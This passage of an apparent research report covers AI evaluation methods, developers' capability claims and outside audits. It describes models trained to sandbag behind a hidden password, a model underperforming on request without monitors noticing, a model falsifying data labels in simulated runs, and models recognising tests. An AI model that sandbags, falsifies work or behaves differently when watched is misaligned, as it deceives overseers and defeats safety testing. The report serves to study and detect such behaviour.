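A tester can also give the model tools, such as a command line, a programming environment or internet access, or have several copies of it criticize one another's work. Anthropic reports that tools raised Mythos 5's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 59.0% to 64.5%, and Opus 4.8's from 49.8% to 57.9%. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, a team of agents scored 93.3% and a single agent 88.0%, though the team used more computation. Internet access also lets a model look up the answers, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam and searched the transcripts for leaks.

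Extra computation has produced some of the largest recent gains. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised the limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, and the estimated time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14. AISI defines the time horizon as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is stricter than the usual 50%. The low limit had also understated the progress between models. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

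According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,550. But each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so each additional point costs more than the last.

Results differ in other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly.

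| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Gain from raised limit | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
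| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. Repeated submissions helped partly because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, as with pass@k.

Repeated submissions also helped more when the model got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 9.3 points when the model had to judge its own answers and 25.2 points when the software reported whether each one was correct. A hacker often gets that kind of feedback immediately, because the attack either works or doesn't, while someone designing a pathogen would have to wait for laboratory results.

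A model may also fail a test because it refuses the task. Developers can get around this by testing a "helpful-only" version, without the training to refuse harmful requests. Outsiders can't make one for a model whose weights are private, so they depend on the developer for access. The helpful-only version may also differ from the released model in other ways. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for much of its biology testing and did not directly compare it with the final model. Even that version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not affect its conclusions.

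Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the task, usually takes the most work. Testers need suitable examples, computing power and a way to change the model's weights. The result can also be hard to interpret, because a model that passes a test after training on a thousand solved examples may have learned the skill from them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes existing behaviours more likely from training that adds new ones. That distinction matters little for a safety decision if an attacker could do the same training, as anyone can when a developer has published the weights.

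### When to stop

Testers can stop with some confidence when more effort no longer raises the score. For computation, McFadyen and colleagues measure this with

remaining growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀(2)

which gives the points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 27% with 25 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, the remaining growth is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points. They count anything below 1 point as weak growth. By that standard, all ten models tested on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores there are minimums.

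A model whose score stops rising as it gets more tokens may not have reached its limit. A time limit or poor memory may have kept it from using the extra tokens, and a better tool might make the score start rising again. Testers also need separate evidence that the model was not holding back on purpose.

AISI and the security company Irregular also calculate the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because few short runs succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when failed runs use up larger budgets. A business could sensibly stop at the budget where the cost per success is lowest. A safety tester may have to test with larger budgets, because a government that wants one working attack might pay ten times that lowest cost.

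The tester therefore has to decide which attackers to worry about and what resources they could have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to match its elicitation resources to those of the relevant attackers. It credits the developer for this but recommends more detail on what those resources are.

### A score of 35% and a danger line at 50%

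Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on a set of 100 hacking tasks. Its new model scores 35% in a first round of testing. Better prompts, better tools and longer runs raised earlier models' first scores by 10 to 20 points.

If the new model improves as much, it will score between 45% and 55%. The company can't conclude that the model is above or below the line. It can accurately report that the model scored 35% in this setup and that a better setup might bring it to 50%. Chance widens the range, since the standard error is 4.8 points and the 35% score could easily be off by 9 points in either direction.

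If the 35% already includes the better prompts, tools and longer runs, adding 10 to 20 points would count the same improvements twice. The company should then ask only about methods it hasn't tried.

A much lower first score could support a rule-out claim, but only if the test is large enough. If the model scored 25% on 100 tasks, adding the largest past gain and a 95% margin for chance would give 53.5%, which is over the threshold. The same score on 400 tasks would give 49.2%, just under it.

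Even that assumes elicitation can't add more than 20 points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points from the extra tokens alone. Newer models have also tended to benefit more from extra tokens than older ones, so the elicitation gap for last year's model may underestimate this year's.

The company would do better to run the extra elicitation than to guess its effect. If the score levels off at 40% on 400 tasks, the company has a decent case that the model stays below the line even for attackers with resources like its own. If it can't wait for those results, it should protect the model as though it had crossed the line, much as OpenAI did with Astra.

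### Fable 5's refusals

Safety decisions like this one depend on the most a model can do, but a score that measures this can badly mislead a customer, who may write an ordinary prompt, try once and get a version with filters.

Claude Fable 5 is an extreme case. When its filters block a question on a subject such as hacking or biology, Anthropic's apps switch to Opus 4.8, but API users get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers dealt with this. One of them, Vals AI, published two scores for the hardest subset of GPQA, and Anthropic published a third, for Mythos 5.

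| What was tested | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 94.1% |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions | 93.18% |
| Fable 5, with refusals counted as failures | 55.56% |

The 55.56% score put Fable 5 in 94th place. It is a very poor measure of the model's scientific knowledge, because the filters stopped some questions before they reached the model. But it could be the most useful of the three scores for a chemistry company whose software has no fallback model. The 93.18% score is for a product that combines two models, and Opus 4.8 must have supplied about four in ten of the right answers. Someone deciding how well to guard the model's weights should use the 94.1% score, since a thief would not keep the filters.

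The choice hardly mattered on a broader set of business tasks, where Fable 5 scored 75.14% on Vals AI's overall index with the fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. The effect is largest in the subjects the filters cover, including those safety testers care about most.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported Fable 5's and Opus 4.8's work separately. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did without Opus 4.8, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. This compares the models more cleanly than a blended score does, but it leaves out the tasks that the filters interrupted.

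### Do companies' reports support their rule-out claims?

To judge a company's claim that its model lacks an ability, a reader needs to know how hard the company tried to find that ability and what result would have led it to a different conclusion. Critics argued in 2025 that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly left this out, and that the results therefore did not support the companies' conclusions.

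One example is OpenAI's o3, which matched or clearly beat OpenAI's expert baseline on three of four biology tests. OpenAI described the remaining test as close to saturated. It nevertheless concluded that o3 was still "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI did not explain how it reached that conclusion or what score would have reversed it.

Another example was a set of hacking tests Meta ran on one of its models. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the success rate on one group of them rose from 5% to 100%. They agreed with Meta that the model was not dangerous, but objected that Meta had based this conclusion on a test that missed most of what the model could do.

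The o3 criticism is hard to rebut. Companies have good reason to keep their biology questions secret, but they could publish a passing score without revealing them.

Anthropic's June 2026 card does better, explaining both why Mythos 5 might be able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon and why Anthropic concluded that it could not. The strongest evidence for the ability came from an exercise in which six teams used the model to design a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams with one. If all the teams were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in five, so the result fits Anthropic's suggestion that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage but can't establish it. As evidence against the ability, Anthropic reports that the model rarely produced new ideas and that it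 carried out plans after identifying flaws in them.

A reader can follow this reasoning and disagree with it, and part of it looks weak. Anthropic points out that getting the best scientific work from the model takes expertise in both science and language models. Amateurs would therefore probably get less from it than the testers did, but the threshold concerns well-resourced teams, which could hire people with that expertise. Anthropic also expects better prompts and harnesses to fix some of the faults its testers found, such as invented citations, so its elicitation was incomplete. Its conclusions don't name a result that would have put the model over the threshold.

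The card shows that a company can explain a rule-out claim much more fully than was usual in 2025, but it isn't evidence that other companies have started to do so.

### Academic papers on outdated models

Academic papers can also make AI seem less capable than it is, because researchers often test models that are already out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched 112,303 records and used an AI model to pick out 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied work, such as medicine, law or education. Almost all were published between 2022 and April 2026. The study used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to compare the best model tested in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

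The median gap across the 12,668 scorable papers was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In early 2026, GPT-4o, released in 2024, was still most often the best model in a paper.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date, and for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

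Many papers also left out the settings. Of the full texts that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Yet about 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may be unable to tell that the researchers tested a small, old model with its reasoning switched off.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change with a newer model. They also found no sign that papers with negative results used more outdated models than papers with positive ones. But the same delay weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If an old model could do a task, its successors usually can too, whereas a failure by GPT-4o is very weak evidence about the models a hospital could buy in 2026.

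## Looking for deliberate underperformance and understatement

Outdated models and weak tests make AI look less capable without anyone intending it, but some underclaims may be deliberate. A model could choose to underperform, or a person could train or instruct it to. The model could also perform as well as it can while its developer tests it lightly, understates the results or doesn't disclose a stronger model.

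A low score looks the same in all three cases, so people often point to whoever gains from it, but a motive is only a reason to look for evidence. Researchers have trained or told models to underperform many times, so there is good evidence that models can do it under those conditions. There is much less evidence that models do it unprompted, outside scenarios that researchers built to provoke it. It is easy to document that a developer tested a model lightly, but hard to tell whether the developer wanted a low score or ran out of time.

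### Five models and a blinded team

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about detecting sandbagging, run by researchers from the AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five language models, two of which it had trained to underperform. A blue team of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

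The two sandbaggers did badly unless their input contained a hidden password. Their better results with the password showed that they still had the ability. The three honest models were included to penalize a team that suspected every model. To win, the blue team had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50%.

The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then got another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models.

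| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate before training | Blue team's estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training them and two with training. Before it could train the models, the team wrote that Cedar was the only one it was confident about deploying. The team's percentages are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

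Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so the final result doesn't show that the blue team was worse than chance. But these specialists had more access than most outside testers get and still couldn't reliably tell a sandbagger from an honest model.

The blue team mistook Yew's ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, for deliberate ones because it had expected a more capable model. Yew was in effect the same small model that the team had as a trusted reference. A safety team that expects a lot from a new model could easily make the same mistake.

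The readings of internal activity pointed to Cedar from the start, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act, partly because they also raised false alarms about honest models.

### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

Training worked much better. The blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a stronger model's correct solution to a single test question, which restored Cedar's full performance. Oak deliberately underperformed only on the hacking tasks, and the team ran out of time before trying the method on those. After the game, researchers found that a single demonstration raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points, so the method restored full performance in both sandbagging models.

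Unfortunately, it sometimes raised honest models' scores too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test GPQA, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Many models also became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, but only because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

Removing sandbagging is therefore easier than detecting it. Testers have removed it once the model scores close to the best it can, but to detect it they also need to know why the score rose. Suppose the model that scored 35% on hacking tasks, where the danger line is 50%, scored 52% after training on one example. The company should strengthen its safeguards whether the model had hidden the extra ability or learned it from the training, but it would need to know which before accusing the model of sandbagging.

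Even when a model really is sandbagging, its gain from training can overstate its hidden ability. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain went beyond that hidden ability. The researchers also kept whichever stage of training scored best, so the gain includes some luck.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary for general readers, argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It also notes that outside testers often can't train the models they test, and that a perfect demonstration is hard to produce for messy, open-ended work. Training on an example from a different test was less dependable, so testers may need a correct answer to the kind of task they are worried about.

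Taylor and colleagues are cautious about their results. Both sandbaggers were built from Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear right answers. One blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to calculate a reliable detection rate. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform. A model that decided on its own to underperform might be easier to catch, because it might write down its plan while reasoning. But it might also resist the training that worked on Cedar and Oak.

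### Scoring worse than a guesser

To catch people who fake memory loss or other mental impairments, psychologists use a test with two possible answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half of them right by guessing, so anyone who gets far fewer right must be recognizing the correct answers and avoiding them.

The same logic works for a multiple-choice test of an AI model. Suppose the test has 100 questions with four options each. A guesser would get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 4.3. Guessing would produce a score of 20 or lower about one time in seven, so a score of 20 is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance. But it would produce a score of 10 or lower only about once in 7,000 tests. A model that scores 10 almost certainly has some information about the right answers, though the tester should check for a faulty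 answer key before concluding that the model underperformed deliberately.

This test misses most sandbagging. A model that could get 90 questions right but deliberately gets only 40 right still scores well above the 25 expected from guessing. People who fake an impairment also rarely score below chance, so clinicians combine several tests.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether three small language models would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately. The test used 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would give 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

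Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to do badly. The third, Llama 3 8B, responded by favouring certain answer positions, choosing option E or F 58% of the time. This lowered its overall score but raised its score by 33 points on physics questions where E was correct.

The models could avoid right answers, but the instruction to "underperform" didn't lead them to do so. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely option, two of them scored well below 10% in most subjects, and one scored 2.4% in economics.

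Cacioli suggests that testers look for a shift in answer positions instead. That requires an honest run of the same model for comparison, which a tester examining a suspect model may not have. One of the three models favoured option J even when answering normally. Cacioli also kept the options in a fixed order, so a follow-up study would have to shuffle them to confirm that position was the cause.

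These models are tiny by current standards, and a larger one given the same instruction might find the right answers and avoid them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that when testers instructed the model to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it.

### Sandbagging that nobody asked for

A model that can underperform on request may never do so unprompted. Developers look for unprompted sandbagging partly by checking transcripts of their dangerous-capability tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had an AI grader examine 800 transcripts, 500 from biological and chemical tests of a helpful-only version and 300 from hacking tests. The grader rated each transcript for signs of sandbagging on a ten-point scale, and none scored above 1. Anthropic also found no sandbagging when it monitored the model's use inside the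 company.

If the grader always recognized sandbagging, finding none in 800 transcripts would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 0.4%. But the auditing game showed how little transcripts can reveal, and Anthropic calls its check "lightweight". The result makes frequent, clumsy sandbagging unlikely but can't rule out a more careful kind. There is some reason for concern, since a helpful-only version of the earlier Mythos 5 had considered refusing or underperforming on a few biology tasks.

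OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related result from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a simulated research project on AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The models spoiled the data rather than their own test scores, so this isn't sandbagging. But Apollo was measuring what the models tend to do, not what they can do when told to, so the result is some evidence that a model may quietly spoil work without being asked. Apollo warned against reading much into the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests, because it had only three days and Astra often recognized that it was being tested.

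### When a model recognizes a test

In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at extra-high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at extra-high effort.

To deliberately underperform only when tested, a model would first have to recognize that it was in a test. But recognizing a test does not show that a model is holding back. Most students try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. A multiple-choice question about viruses is also easy to recognize as a test.

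A model's output doesn't always show what the model has recognized. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The model was in a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on it. Although nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, the tool's descriptions repeatedly presented the conversation as an exercise for a grader to score, long before that possibility briefly appeared in the model's visible reasoning.

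How often models' reasoning mentions a possible test depends heavily on the setting. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found that Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In the employees' original sessions the rate was 0.76%, so models sometimes mistake real work for a test.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, while Mythos 5.1 did so about as often as its predecessors. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses newer figures based on models' internal activity as well as their words. Anthropic's AI judge gave 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts a score of at least 6 out of 10 for recognizing a test, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for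 Opus 5.

A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the recognition affected something the model did. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The complaint is fair because a model that is slightly more polite in tests and a model that hides a dangerous skill could both have a rate of 43%.

One way to estimate how recognizing a test affects a model's behaviour is to leave out the runs in which a model mentioned being tested. OpenAI did this with its employees' coding tasks. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on all the tasks, and about 57% fewer on those where neither model mentioned being tested. The runs in which a model mentioned being tested therefore don't explain Astra's better behaviour, though Astra recognizing tests without saying so still might. A similar comparison on a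 hacking test would help show whether models also score lower when they recognize a test.

### Developers and their thresholds

A developer can understate a model's ability by choosing how to count its refusals. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.3%, below OpenAI's warning line of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions or answered them only in part, as its safety training intends. OpenAI counted all of these as successes, which raised the score to 90%, and it treated Astra as having "High" biological capability. A developer that wanted a low number could have published only the 63.3%.

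This correction works only when the model refuses openly. If Astra had given wrong answers to the same questions, OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to adjust the score.

OpenAI also rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its framework. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It required OpenAI to encrypt copies of the model, monitor all of its tool use inside the company and pause any work that did not meet the new rules. Evidently, companies sometimes report crossing a threshold despite the incentive to stay below it.

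But this was an easy case, because nobody could have passed off a model that scored 100% on ExploitBench as a mediocre hacker. A frightening rating can also be good publicity. The incentive should matter most in close cases, where a small change in testing or wording could decide the outcome. In the same system card, OpenAI placed Astra below "Critical" in biology and below "High" in AI self-improvement, and the hacking rating is no evidence for either claim.

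For the biology judgment, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests with three new ones, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests in the new set. Changing tests just when a decision depends on them invites suspicion. OpenAI reduced the problem by publishing results from the retired tests one last time so that readers could compare results.

Developers can change the thresholds too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updates the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such a change can make a threshold stricter, looser or just clearer, so readers have to compare the old and new wording before drawing conclusions. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which a company would be unlikely to do if its aim were to reassure people.

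A rule-out claim can also gradually become an understatement. In late September Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. One reason was that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had placed below the same threshold three weeks earlier. If a developer relied on such comparisons alone, several modest improvements could take a model over the threshold without any single step looking alarming. Checking for specific weaknesses is a better safeguard against gradual change. Anthropic did this too, and found that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

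### Stronger models that customers can't see

A claim about a developer's best model can go out of date within weeks. On September 1, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two versions of its "latest and most capable" language model. By September 23, METR (2026) had recorded its observations of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it believed was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR published those observations on November 9. Anthropic's description may well have been true when it appeared, but anyone who relied on it in October would have underestimated what the company had.

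Testing takes time, and Anthropic had given METR access before the release, so the delay isn't evidence of concealment. But the delay is a good reason to read such descriptions narrowly. OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had "ever broadly deployed", which leaves out any model it has kept to itself or given only to selected partners. OpenAI could have had a stronger model, though the wording isn't evidence that it did. A government preparing its networks for attack should therefore ask developers directly about models they have trained but not released.

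## Getting claims checked by outsiders

A developer's answer to that question is itself a claim, and outsiders can check it only as far as the developer lets them in. Anyone with a credit card can rerun a public benchmark, but finding out what a company keeps to itself takes access to its records and staff. Each level of access can catch different errors:

| Access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
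|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a public test through the paid service | Misreported scores, and variants or settings that customers can't get | Leaked answers and faulty answer keys, which distort the rerun too |
| A held-out test that its owner runs | Memorized answers and training aimed at the public questions | Mistakes in the secret questions, and abilities behind safety filters |
| Early access before release | Overclaims and dangerous abilities, before anyone relies on the model | Anything that takes longer to find than the developer allows |
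| Reasoning text and internal results | Cheating, signs that the model recognized a test, and results the developer left out | Anything in records that the tester didn't know to ask for |
| A full audit, with records and staff interviews | Light elicitation, understated risks and unreleased models | Anything that staff conceal |

METR needed more than a list of final scores to work out how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on cheating. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using public documents, its own time-horizon measurement, and unpublished evidence from Anthropic (METR, 2026).

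Outsiders can rerun tests on almost any model on sale without anyone's permission. Deeper access costs more, and only the developer can grant it.

### Eight scores on GPQA

Epoch AI reran a benchmark to check whether developers report their scores accurately. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared the developer's published score on the hardest subset of GPQA with its own result.

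| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
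| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.

Epoch AI divided each gap by its standard error. The largest result was 1.0, well below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically, and found no evidence that they had inflated their GPQA scores by majority voting.

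This is good evidence that outright misreporting was uncommon on this test. Even Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick was only 2.8 points above Epoch AI's, despite Yann LeCun's remark about fudged results.

But the comparison could easily have missed small exaggerations. By Epoch AI's rule, a developer could have added roughly 4 to 6 points to its score without the gap becoming significant. Most of the standard error comes from having only 198 questions, but the developers presumably used the same 198, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores and had little effect on the gap. Excluding Mistral, six of the seven published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points in the developers' favour. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, at least six of seven would favour the developers about one time in 16. The developers may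 have used slightly better prompts, or the pattern may be luck.

The result may not apply to other benchmarks. GPQA is a multiple-choice test that needs almost no harness, unlike the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, for which ARC Prize publishes scores from two harnesses. Rerunning a benchmark also can't reveal contamination.

### FrontierMath and o3

Whether held-out questions solve the contamination problem depends on who holds them. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025). Few readers knew that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had most of the solutions.

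Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as a funder but didn't explain what OpenAI could see. OpenAI's access became public in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the funding.

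Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

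OpenAI had also agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the o3 score accurately, but he wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model" on the 50 held-back problems. The Decoder quoted him in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

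In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and scored it at about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch AI an updated set of 290, so the gap is about four standard errors, too large to be chance. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computation, or that the different problems might explain the gap. ARC Prize, which had tested the December model on its own puzzles, confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products. OpenAI's December chart had also shown a lower score for o3, close to Epoch AI's, but news headlines used the 25% figure.

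The 25% was therefore probably a real score for a system that customers never received. The gap doesn't suggest that OpenAI trained on the problems, since a model that had memorized them would probably have retained many after release. Epoch AI's test is much better evidence of what customers could expect.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. The 50 held-back problems are a useful but incomplete safeguard, because a company that has the problems could hire mathematicians to solve them. OpenAI has also commissioned harder problems from Epoch AI, so it is still worth asking who can see the answers behind a FrontierMath score.

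### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Risk reports are harder to check than test scores because their main claims are judgments. Anthropic argues in its risk reports that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is low, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a small survey of how staff used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

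METR reached a similar verdict in October on a later report, which claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

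Outside reviewers' reasons matter more than their agreement. If they conclude that a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, that conclusion may not hold for the next model. Good safeguards would be a more lasting reason.

The reviewers had Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if everything in that version was true.

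METR got much deeper access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and time with researchers who could explain them, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

This access revealed a small underclaim. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible,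 but it omitted how close the estimate was to 2.

The difference could matter for safety decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic calculates for its own models, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks put that figure anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

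In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it.

A reader can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors speed up their own work. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

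Anthropic's reason is plausible, and a safety group especially should not want a guide to faster AI research published. But Anthropic also chose what to withhold, and the public has to trust METR's judgment that the rest supports its conclusions.

### Who controls the evaluator

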